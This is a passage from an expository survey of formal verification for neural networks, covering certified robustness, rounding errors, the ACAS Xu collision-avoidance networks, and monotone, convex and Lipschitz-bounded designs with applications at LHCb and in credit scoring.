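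Making a network bigger can raise its accuracy under attack but reduce the share of images on which it can be proved robust. With the stability term on MNIST at ε = 0.3, Xiao's larger network withstood the attack on 93.3% of images, compared with 92.1% for the smaller one. However, the larger network was proved robust on only 59.6% of images, compared with 80.7% for the smaller one.

Taken to the extreme, making a network easy to verify could produce one that answers "cat" to everything. Such a network has no unstable neurons, takes no time to verify, and is perfectly robust for any ε, but it is useless. It scores poorly on certified accuracy, because a proof counts only where the label is correct. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of test pictures in each of its ten classes, so the constant network has a certified accuracy of 10%. That is still higher than the 7.1% of the network in the table before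 the stability term was added, even though that network labelled half of the pictures correctly. Reports of certified accuracy should therefore include ordinary accuracy as well.

### How large a network can be

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verification tools at a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes 16 regular sets of problems and 9 extended ones. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits for one set add up to at most six hours. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, which discouraged guessing. α,β-CROWN ranked first of seven tools, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

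The problem sets included classifiers for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (larger relatives of CIFAR-10), the image network VGG-16, and the small networks of the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance system. Not every tool attempted every set. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

The best tools can verify robustness for networks with more than a million neurons, but anything beyond a few million remains a challenge, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025). In 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin verified a property of a CIFAR-100 classifier whose weights take up about 95 megabytes, or about 24 million weights at the usual 32 bits each. The linear bounds were tight enough that the verifier did not have to split the problem. This was one problem from the 2024 competition, and success on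 it doesn't mean that the network is robust on most pictures.

During branch and bound, α,β-CROWN stores adjustable slopes for the ReLUs in every open case. In experiments on graphics processors, these slopes took up far more memory than the weights, contrary to the researchers' expectations. For a six-layer MNIST network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes, so splitting the weights between two processors saved no memory. The number of neurons and cases therefore limits memory as well as time, and a designer who reduces the number of unstable neurons may help with both. The verifier also ran correctly on a transformer, the type of network behind language models, but this one had only about 75,000 parameters, while current language models have billions.

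Some tools handle larger networks by giving weaker guarantees. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode that runs the network on a sample of inputs and derives a probabilistic guarantee. It works for any architecture, and the computation it needs grows only with the computation needed to run the network. The paper applies it to networks that mark regions in lung X-rays and are too large for exact analysis. This may be enough for some purposes, but the guarantee no longer covers every input in X, so the method is closer to testing than to proof.

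### Proofs about real numbers, programs with rounding

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the computer that runs it rounds after every operation, most often to 32 bits. Manino and colleagues illustrate the difference with SoftSign, the function x / (1 + |x|), which some designers use as a non-linear step. Over the real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A correct proof over the real numbers that SoftSign never decreases would therefore not hold for the program.

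Rounding also makes the order of additions matter. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 changes nothing, so adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Different hardware and software libraries add in different orders, and the usual file format for networks doesn't specify the order. Manino and colleagues report that the differences are large enough to invalidate many of verifiers' proofs. A verifier that is sound for the network on paper can therefore prove properties that the network running in an aircraft doesn't have.

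A proof is safer against rounding error when the proven bound clears the requirement by a wide margin. In the small example above, the requirement was y > 0.5 and the linear bound gave y ≥ 1, a difference too large for rounding in so few operations to use up. An engineer could demand such a margin from any network, but would also need a limit on the total rounding error, which is harder to find for millions of operations in an unknown order. PyRAT, the tool that came third in 2025, takes rounding into account when it computes its bounds. NNV3 covers a related problem, the rounding of stored weights to fewer bits. With every weight in one layer of an MNIST network off by up to 0.2% of the layer's range, about what 8-bit storage causes, it proved that 69 of 100 pictures keep their label, where an earlier method proved 13. NNV3 doesn't yet model the rounded arithmetic such a network would use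 when running.

One alternative is to verify the C code directly, as Astrée does. Manino's group tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, ranging from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict for 11% of them and a wrong verdict for 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Such code easily satisfies Holzmann's restrictions, but the tools had to verify properties of the numbers it computes.

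One could also build networks that never round. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, use networks in which Boolean gates (AND, OR and the like) replace the multiplications. Training chooses the gates. A tool can translate the resulting circuit directly into a logical formula and pass it to a SAT solver, which searches for values that make the formula true. The group used this to check fairness and global robustness, which covers all inputs rather than only those near chosen pictures. They report strong predictive performance on five datasets. The problem is still NP-complete in general, for the reason given at the start, but the formula describes the circuit exactly, so a proof about the formula also holds for the network's actual computation.

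## Small networks that replace a table in the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system

The neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, are a very favourable case for verification. Once a second, the system takes a few numbers describing the drone and a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", meaning that no turn is necessary, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right (1.5 or 3 degrees per second). Each network has only five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons, and a table already gives the right output for millions of situations.

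### The table and why it did not fit

The table comes from a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action, together with rewards and penalties. A state here has seven parts: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The score of advisory a in state s is

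Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + the expected value of the best Q(s′, a′) in the next state s′,

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward. Dynamic programming computes these scores before the drone ever flies, working back from the end of an encounter. To take invented numbers, suppose a collision scores −1,000, a turn advisory −5 and everything else 0. If flying straight on leads to a collision with a probability of 2%, and turning cuts this to 0.1%, then "clear of conflict" scores −20 and the turn scores −5 − 1 = −6, so the turn is better.

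The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) starts from a version that engineers had already reduced by a factor of 180, mostly by dropping points where the scores vary smoothly. That version still had 120 million points with five scores each, or over 2 gigabytes. Older certified avionics could hold perhaps 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Engineers couldn't save space by storing only the best advisory at each point, because the system needs the scores to handle imprecise sensor readings. It averages the scores over several states the aircraft might be in before it picks an advisory.

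Julian and colleagues first trained one network of about 600,000 parameters to reproduce the scores. It took up 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size, and its best advisory differed from the table's at 2% of the points, compared with more than 6% for decision trees of up to 100 megabytes. But running the network took 50 times as long as looking up the table, so the group replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. Only one runs at a time. Each smaller network had six layers of 45 neurons. The version that most verification researchers have studied uses six layers of 50 and takes up less than 3 megabytes in total.

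A small error in the scores can change which advisory ranks first, because the best and second-best advisories often have almost equal scores. Trained with the usual squared error, the single network reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. Penalising errors in the dangerous direction more heavily raised this to 90–94%.

The table also contained a penalty that made some scores drop by up to 15 at the edge of a narrow band, and a continuous function fits such a jump badly. The group removed the penalty from the training data and used ordinary code to add it back afterwards. In 10 million simulated encounters, this and a further correction to the training lowered the rate of near mid-air collisions from 1.85 to 1.45 per 10,000, slightly below the table's 1.47. However, the networks reversed the direction of a turn in 3.1% of encounters, compared with 2.7% for the table.

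### Ten properties

Even many simulations test only some of the possible inputs. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove statements about whole regions of inputs. In the networks they analysed, the advisory with the lowest score is the best. The times below are totals for all the networks tested, excluding runs that hit the time limit.

| Situation | Required output | Networks | Result | Hours |
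|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear" at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2. As in 1 | "Clear" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder close, head-on | Not "clear" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly | Not "clear" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
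| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | "Clear" or weak left | 1 | False | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away, previous advisory strong left | "Clear" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

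The verification took about ten days of computing. It was feasible because the verifier had to split on only a fraction of the 300 neurons, with at most 69 nested splits. Splitting on about a tenth of the neurons often fixed the state of all the others. The verifier uses floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues do not claim that its answers are strictly sound.

Two of the ten properties turned out to be false. For property 8, the tool found an input on which the network's output differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 failed on 35 networks because they are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The researchers judged this behaviour acceptable, so the requirement itself was wrong. Even with a table to work from, people found it hard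 to write ten correct requirements for the networks.

Property 3 covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and flying towards the drone. The proof, which took about 11 minutes per network, shows that no combination of distance, angles and speeds in this region makes any of the 42 networks output "clear of conflict". However, the property applies only when both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. The networks need this property, but it can't keep the aircraft apart at that point, because even a strong turn would move the drone sideways by less than 25 feet.

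### Collisions in the closed loop

Each of the ten properties concerns a single run of a network. In flight, an advisory changes the drone's heading, which changes the inputs a second later and possibly the next advisory. Showing that aircraft stay apart therefore requires analyzing the network and the moving aircraft together as a closed loop.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted this under assumptions that favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows every advisory instantly and exactly. They define a collision as the two aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. Each encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, just outside the system's range.

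Their search runs backwards from the collisions. They cover all possible collisions with 1,267,200 small sets of states, each with a range of positions, speeds and headings and a last advisory. For each set, they compute where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the drone was following that advisory. They then run the networks on these earlier states and keep only the ones where a network does give that advisory. They repeat this second by second. If every branch runs out of states, no encounter can end in that set of collisions. If a branch reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it is a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

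A set of earlier states contains infinitely many points, so Bak and Tran could not run the networks on all of them. They changed the system to round positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, which leaves a finite number of cases to try. The method uses only the networks' outputs, so their size and architecture hardly matter. When the search finds a collision, Bak and Tran replay it without the rounding. If the collision disappears, they refine the grid and search again. They prove that this process ends either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a collision in the original one.

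It found collisions in the original system, usually within a minute. In one, a fast intruder approaches from behind and the drone is already moving out of its way, but the network commands a turn that brings the drone back into the intruder's path. In another, the advisory flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, as the intruder's bearing passes from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as inputs at opposite ends of the range.

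Most of the collisions involved a slow drone, so Bak and Tran tried a narrower range of speeds. They proved the rounded system safe when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at any speed up to 1,200. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. The proof failed for drone speeds between 950 and 1,000, and they found a real collision with the drone at 964.1 feet per second. They also proved safety with the drone fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185.

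The first of these ranges is of limited use because nearly all of it lies above the speeds for which engineers are designing the system. The standards for ACAS X systems assume ground speeds of up to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second. Both proofs are also for the system with rounding, which nobody had proposed to use in flight.

Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. Under the same ideal assumptions, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 collisions on average when the aircraft flew at the same height, and 0.07 when they were closing vertically. But Bak and Tran ran only the networks, not the table, so their results don't show how many of the collisions come from the compression and how many the table would also have caused.

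Splitting the closed-loop problem in two lets network verifiers help solve it. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer reuse results from control theory, which can establish a set of commands that keep a system safe for unlimited time. A network verifier then only has to show that the network's output always stays within that set. The verifier still checks single runs of the network, but the property it checks is now one that keeps the aircraft apart.

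### Storing the network's mistakes

Another option is to check a network against the entire existing table and keep every part of the table that the network gets wrong. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) built such a hybrid in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They divided the input space into boxes whose corners are grid points of the table. For each box, a verifier checks that the network can give only advisories that the table also gives there. If the verifier cannot confirm this, the table entries for the box go into a small extra table, which its developers call a safety net. In flight, the system looks in the extra table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry there.

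Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, summarise the results. In one configuration, the networks agreed with the table on 95.4% of cases and took up about 122 megabytes, with an extra table of only 162 kilobytes. In another, they agreed on 95.8% and took up 218 megabytes, with an extra table of 39 kilobytes. (The 122 megabytes are for layers of 50 neurons, and are some forty times what Katz and colleagues give for 45 networks of that width, so the figure may include more than the weights.)

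Christensen and colleagues built hybrids for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source versions of the real systems. HCAS gives turn advisories, and VCAS gives advisories to climb or descend. They ran every network on every grid point and stored each point where it was wrong, so they did not need a verifier. Overfitting was not a concern either, because the networks only had to memorise a finite table.

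| System | Networks | Grid points per network | Agreement with table | Size of networks | Size of extra table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 40 | 53,792 | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB |
| VCAS | 9 | 4,053,465 | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

An error rate of about 2% on the 36 million grid points of VCAS means storing some 800,000 exceptions, which make up over 99% of the system's size. Christensen and colleagues compare both hybrids with the 4 gibibytes that the full ACAS X table needs. This comparison overstates the method's savings, because HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems. HCAS, for example, fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second.

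A fairer comparison is with a plain list of the best advisory at each grid point, since these networks no longer reproduce the scores either. At one byte per point, the list would take up about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. Both lists would be smaller than the hybrids and give exactly the same advisories. However, the VCAS hybrid stores its exceptions inefficiently, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format would shrink it to about 20 MiB, smaller than the list. They present the work as a demonstration of the method and expect a hybrid for the real ACAS X to be considerably larger.

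The two versions guarantee different things. The 2026 hybrid gives the table's advisory at every grid point. In flight, the system rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point and uses the table's advisory for that point. The proof does not show that this advisory is a good one for the actual state. The 2021 guarantee covers every point inside the boxes, including those between grid points, but Damour and colleagues obtained it only for aircraft with no vertical separation and two fixed speeds, 438 feet per second for the drone and 414 for the intruder. These restrictions left 304,000 boxes in three dimensions.

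Both versions treat the table as the specification. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* develops them along with a certification argument for ACAS Xu. If the regulator has accepted the table, it is sensible to require a network to match it. But matching it does not prove that aircraft stay apart, because a perfect copy of the table repeats the table's mistakes.

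### A network that recommends a cruising altitude

Collins Aerospace, an avionics firm, has taken a less critical network further towards approval. In its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude to the pilot, a compact network replaces an algorithm that needs a lot of computation. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the company and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose this function because it is not very critical to safety. The pilot can ignore the suggestion, and the function has design assurance level D, the second lowest of aviation's five levels.

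The FAA handles novel certification questions through documents called issue papers. Collins submitted a description of the network and its intended operating conditions, an account of the training data and procedure, and test results showing that the network met its requirements. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing airworthiness rules. An approved issue paper records the agreement and applies to several FAA equipment standards.

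Collins has also worked on proving limits on a network's error. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025), a talk by a Collins engineer, describes a method for networks that approximate a known function with a few bounded inputs. The method divides the input space into regions and uses abstract interpretation to check that the error stays below a set limit at every point in each region. Where the check fails, engineers compute more values of the original function and divide the region further.

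Suppose the original function lies between 34,000 and 34,400 feet throughout a region, and the verifier proves that the network's output lies between 33,900 and 34,600 feet. The error is then at most 600 feet. If the limit is 500 feet, the region needs to be divided. This argument requires knowing how much the original function can vary between the points where it has been computed, which is easier to know for a smooth function than for one with jumps like those in the ACAS Xu scores. Clavière reports a successful proof for an avionics function but does not name the function, so the proof may or may not concern the cruise-level network.

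None of these networks is known to be in service. The ACAS Xu networks are an early prototype, and HCAS and VCAS are research models. The FAA and Collins have agreed only on how to show that the cruise-level network complies with the rules.

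## Networks built to be monotone, convex or Lipschitz-bounded

Each ACAS Xu network needed its own proof, and engineers who retrain a network have to prove everything again. Some networks are designed so that their form guarantees certain properties for every setting of the weights it allows, and nobody has to run a verifier after training. Holzmann's ban on recursion works the same way. Training for stability, by contrast, still requires a verifier afterwards.

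### Monotone networks

A function is monotone in an input if raising that input, with all the others fixed, never lowers the output. For example, a lender might want a credit score that is monotone in income.

The simplest way to build a monotone network is to allow only non-negative weights and activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU. Raising an input then can't lower any neuron in the first layer, because it can't lower the neuron's weighted sum and the activation function never decreases. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, so raising an input can't lower the output.

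The same-sign design rules out more functions than necessary. With ReLU neurons, the slope of such a network can only increase, so the network can't represent a score that rises with income and then levels off, like min(x, 1). Activations that level off avoid this problem, but the network is still monotone in every input, whether or not the lender wants that. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, trace the design to a 1998 paper by Sill and complain that most constrained designs either express too little or perform poorly because they are needlessly complex.

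Their own construction starts from a network g whose slope in each input lies between −λ and λ, and adds λ times the inputs that should be monotone:

f(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of the chosen inputs).

The slope of f in a chosen input then lies between 0 and 2λ, so f never decreases as that input increases. It can still increase or decrease with the other inputs. The function min(x, 1) can be built this way with λ = 0.5 and g(x) = 0.5 − 0.5·|x − 1|. This g has slope 0.5 up to x = 1 and −0.5 after that, and adding 0.5x gives min(x, 1).

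Limits on the weights bound the slopes of g. Suppose no first-layer weight exceeds λ in absolute value, and the absolute values of the weights entering each later neuron add up to at most 1. If one input changes by 1, each sum in the first layer changes by at most λ. Each later neuron combines these changes with a total absolute weight of at most 1, so the later neurons and the output also change by at most λ.

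ReLU meets the requirement that the activation not amplify changes, but a ReLU network under these limits can't represent the g in the example, which uses its full permitted slope on both sides of the bend. The usual way to build |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the limits allow the two output weights to add up to only 1, which gives |x|/2. In *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018), Anil, Lucas and Grosse replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts the neurons' values in small groups. Sorting x and −x puts the larger value, |x|, first, so an output weight of 1 on the first value gives |x| at full slope.

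### Input-convex networks

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Convexity is useful when a controller searches for the input with the lowest predicted cost. A search that always moves downhill can get stuck in a hollow that isn't the lowest point. A convex function has no such hollows, so when the search can go no lower, it has found the minimum.

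Amos and colleagues introduced networks with this property in *Input Convex Neural Networks* (2016). Each layer computes

z′ = σ(Wz + Sx + b),

where z is the previous layer's output, x is the network's original input and σ is the activation. The weights W between hidden layers must be non-negative, and σ must be convex and never decrease, as ReLU does. The weights S and the constants b may have any sign. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, adding the linear term Sx + b keeps it convex, and so does applying σ. A negative weight in W would turn one of the convex functions upside down. To enforce the rule during training, one can simply replace negative weights with zero after every update, as *Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) explains.

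These networks can approximate any convex function on a bounded region. The maximum of enough linear functions approximates any such function, and a network can compute the maximum of two linear functions p and q as q + ReLU(p − q), then repeat the step to include the others. These networks can't represent a cost function with two separate low points, so Amos and colleagues also describe partially convex networks, which are convex in some inputs, such as the settings a controller can choose, and unrestricted in others, such as sensor readings.

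Controllers often plan several steps ahead by feeding each prediction back into the network. The prediction then passes through S, so *Real-Time Machine-Learning-Based Optimization Using Input Convex Long Short-Term Memory Network* (2023) requires S to be non-negative as well. *Optimal Control Via Neural Networks* (2018) recovers some of the flexibility this constraint removes by supplying −u alongside every control input u, so the network can compute ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) without a negative weight.

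The same paper describes the resulting solution as unique and globally optimal. Convexity guarantees that it is globally optimal but not that it is unique, because many settings can share the same lowest predicted cost in a convex ReLU network. The controller will reliably minimize the predicted cost, but if the network predicts badly, the setting it chooses may not minimize the actual cost.

### A certificate from a single run

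A Lipschitz bound limits how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input, with both changes measured here as straight-line distances. Multiplying by a weight matrix stretches distances by at most a factor called the matrix's norm. The activation functions ReLU and GroupSort don't stretch them. The bounds of successive layers multiply, so a network whose layers all have norm at most 1 has an overall bound of 1.

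For a classifier, the Lipschitz bound L and the gap between the top two scores give a radius within which the label can't change. Suppose L = 1 and the network gives a picture 1.2 for "cat" and 0.7 for "dog", a gap of 0.5. If the picture moves by a distance r, the list of scores moves by at most r. The gap shrinks most if "cat" falls by r/√2 and "dog" rises by r/√2, which shrinks it by √2·r. The label therefore can't change within a radius of 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. For any other L, the radius is the gap divided by √2·L.

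On CIFAR-10, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.35 covers changing one colour value by about 90 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values by about 1.6 steps each. The robustness results in the earlier table come from tests that limited the change to each value separately, so they aren't comparable with results for this radius.

The same formula is nearly useless for an ordinary network. Most such networks have some Lipschitz bound, but multiplying the norms of the layers usually gives a very large number and therefore a tiny radius. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), gives an example using one CIFAR-10 photograph. A standard network had a gap of 10.2, which shrank to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a bound of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph.

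A Lipschitz bound of 1 doesn't guarantee large gaps between the labels' scores. A network that multiplies everything by 0.001 also satisfies the bound, and the radii it certifies are correct but tiny. Training therefore penalises the network when the correct label leads by less than √2 times the desired radius. Even then, the radius varies from picture to picture and shrinks to zero at the boundary between two labels. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) notes that no useful classifier can be robust everywhere.

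### Keeping every layer at norm 1

Parseval networks, an early method, added a penalty that pulled each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, which preserves the length of every vector. In practice, running more than a few correction steps after each update takes too much computation, so the matrices end up only nearly orthogonal and the strict guarantee no longer holds.

Later methods let training adjust unrestricted numbers and compute the weights from them by a formula that always gives a norm of at most 1. The Cayley transform is one such formula. It takes any square matrix θ, forms A = θ − θᵀ (θᵀ is θ with rows and columns swapped), and uses the weights

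W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. In two dimensions, A has a single free number a in its upper right corner and −a in its lower left. If a = 1, W is a quarter turn. Any other value of a gives a rotation by some other angle, and rotations preserve lengths. Training can choose whatever a it likes and can't produce a layer that stretches anything, which is about as close as networks come to a language in which an error can't be written.

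Another group of designs, including the CPL, SLL and Sandwich layers, includes the activation in the layer's formula. Several are derived from semidefinite conditions, which are matrix inequalities that limit how much a weight matrix and its activation can together stretch distances. With a single input, weight 1 and no constant term, the CPL layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. ReLU alone is flat for negative inputs, but this layer has a slope of 1 or −1 on either side of zero because it also passes x through.

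Anil's group proved that GroupSort networks under the weight limits used for monotone networks can approximate any function with the corresponding Lipschitz bound. They left open the case of Euclidean distance, which most image certificates use. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb then proved in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) that ReLU networks with pass-through connections can approximate any function with a Lipschitz bound of 1 on a bounded region. Brau and colleagues point out that these theorems cover functions with one output, and that nobody knows whether they extend to functions with several, such as classifiers with more than two labels.

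For the monotone construction, λ can be as large as the task requires, so in theory the limit on slopes need not exclude any monotone function with a Lipschitz bound. Nolte and colleagues prove this for one way of limiting the weights. For the variant that trained best in their experiments, they report only that they never found a function it couldn't fit.

Attention, the operation at the core of language models, has no Lipschitz bound. It multiplies together numbers computed from the input, and even the simplest such product, x·x, gets steeper without limit as x grows. Researchers have designed substitutes with Lipschitz bounds, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier.

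### Certified accuracy on photographs

BRONet and LipNeXt (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) have the best certified accuracies among Lipschitz-bounded networks in 2025 and 2026. LipNeXt keeps its matrices orthogonal by restricting training updates to the set of orthogonal matrices. It replaces convolution, which combines neighbouring pixels, with shifts that move some of the numbers one place sideways, up or down. The table gives the figures that Hu and colleagues report. ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

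| Pictures | Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 36/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 36/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 55.8% | 108/255 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | 36/255 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 36/255 |
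| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 |

A radius of 36/255 is small. On CIFAR-10, it allows a change of one step in each of 1,296 of the 3,072 colour values. The last row describes a separate network that was trained for the larger radius and lost 16 points of ordinary accuracy in exchange for the extra robustness.

The best unconstrained networks classify about 99% of CIFAR-10 and about 90% of ImageNet correctly, usually after training on many additional images. A plain ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters and trained only on ImageNet, reaches about 76%. The constraint therefore now lowers accuracy by a few percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by at least 19 on ImageNet, even though the constrained ImageNet network is about eighty times larger than ResNet-50.

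Both gaps have been closing. Hu's group claims a 3-point improvement on ImageNet at radius 36/255, although BRONet came within half a point of LipNeXt when trained with extra generated images, which LipNeXt didn't use there. The gain at radius 1 is clearer, since the earlier network in their comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2%. Xiao's larger network was harder to prove robust, but here computing the certificate takes only a subtraction and a division at any size. Widening LipNeXt fourfold also raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% on a 400-class subset of ImageNet.

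The need for more training data may be the harder constraint. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

### The certificate and rounding

These networks don't need a verifier to search for counterexamples, but certifying them still requires computing the norms and running the network, both of which involve rounding. The common method for computing a norm approaches it from below, so stopping early underestimates the norm and makes the certified radius too large.

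Rounding in the network itself is a subtler problem, because it can make a certificate false even when the certifier's own arithmetic is exact. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested such a certifier, whose code also has a machine-checked proof. On three ordinarily trained networks, he found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. His search found none at the radii people use.

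He then altered the MNIST network as an attacker might, adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and changing the output layer's constants to cancel it. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, and constants don't affect the Lipschitz bound, so the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. On a computer, the huge numbers caused rounding errors large enough to obscure the small ones. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but for 24 of the approved images, Murray found another image within the certified radius that the network labelled differently.

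Murray calculates how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within the radius, and requires the gap to cover that too. This check takes milliseconds per image and rejects every certificate he had refuted. A larger Lipschitz bound wouldn't fix the rounding problem, because rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are arbitrarily close.

### Particle selection at LHCb

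The LHCb experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider must filter about 30 million proton–proton crossings a second, far more than it can store. A system called the trigger selects which to keep and permanently discards the rest. Part of the trigger identifies particles containing a b quark, which typically fly about a centimetre before they decay. *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) describes the networks that do this, each with four hidden layers of 16, 32, 64 and 32 neurons. The network for pairs of particle tracks takes nine inputs and is monotone in four of them, including momentum and a measure of how clearly the tracks miss the collision point.

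Physicists want the trigger to keep unusual events, including kinds that nobody has simulated. Ordinary training can teach a network to reject them, because detector faults also produce extreme values and are labeled as background in the training data. In a simplified test by Nolte's group, an unconstrained network learned to reject particles that had flown too far. The Lipschitz bound instead keeps the score from changing sharply when the detector's readings drift within their normal precision.

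On simulated decays of a type left out of the training data, the constrained network kept more of the far-flying particles than an unconstrained network of the same size, and about as many of the others. In the simplified test, monotonicity had reduced overall efficiency by a few percent. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) reports that the networks also outperform the decision trees LHCb used before. LHCb has since added two smaller Lipschitz-bounded networks to the first stage of its trigger, to recognise muons and electrons. *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks* (Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reports that they performed better overall than simple cut-offs, though only on simulated data.

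However, the guarantee doesn't stop the trigger from favouring short-lived particles over long-lived ones, and many of the physicists' measurements need a trigger without that bias. The networks receive only quantities correlated with lifetime, not the lifetime itself, so monotonicity in those quantities can't guarantee anything about lifetime. Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes* how this became a problem when the number of visible collisions per crossing rose from 1.1 to 5.3. Tracks from different collisions now often combine into false candidates that seem to have lived very long, and a network can learn to give lower scores to long-lived candidates as a result.

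For one simulated decay, the pair network's efficiency fell by about 2.5 percentage points for each picosecond of lifetime beyond four. Albrecht and colleagues added a penalty for this dependence to the training, which reduced the fall to about 1.1 points but did not guarantee any limit on it.

### A credit model that is monotone in income

Nolte's group also tested their construction on a public benchmark that uses loan records to predict who will default. They required the predicted risk never to fall as bankruptcies or the debt-to-income ratio increased, and never to rise as credit score, length of employment or income increased. Their network had 753 parameters and an accuracy of 65.4%. A rival method from 2020, which trains with a penalty until the network passes a solver's check, used 8,502 parameters and reached 65.2%.

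A model that assigns every applicant the same risk meets all five requirements but is useless, like the classifier that answers "cat" to every input.

The requirements also apply only to comparisons between otherwise identical applicants. Someone who leaves a job of ten years for a better-paid one has a higher income but less time in their current job. The model may then predict a higher risk without breaking any rule, although the applicant would probably say they were penalized for earning more.

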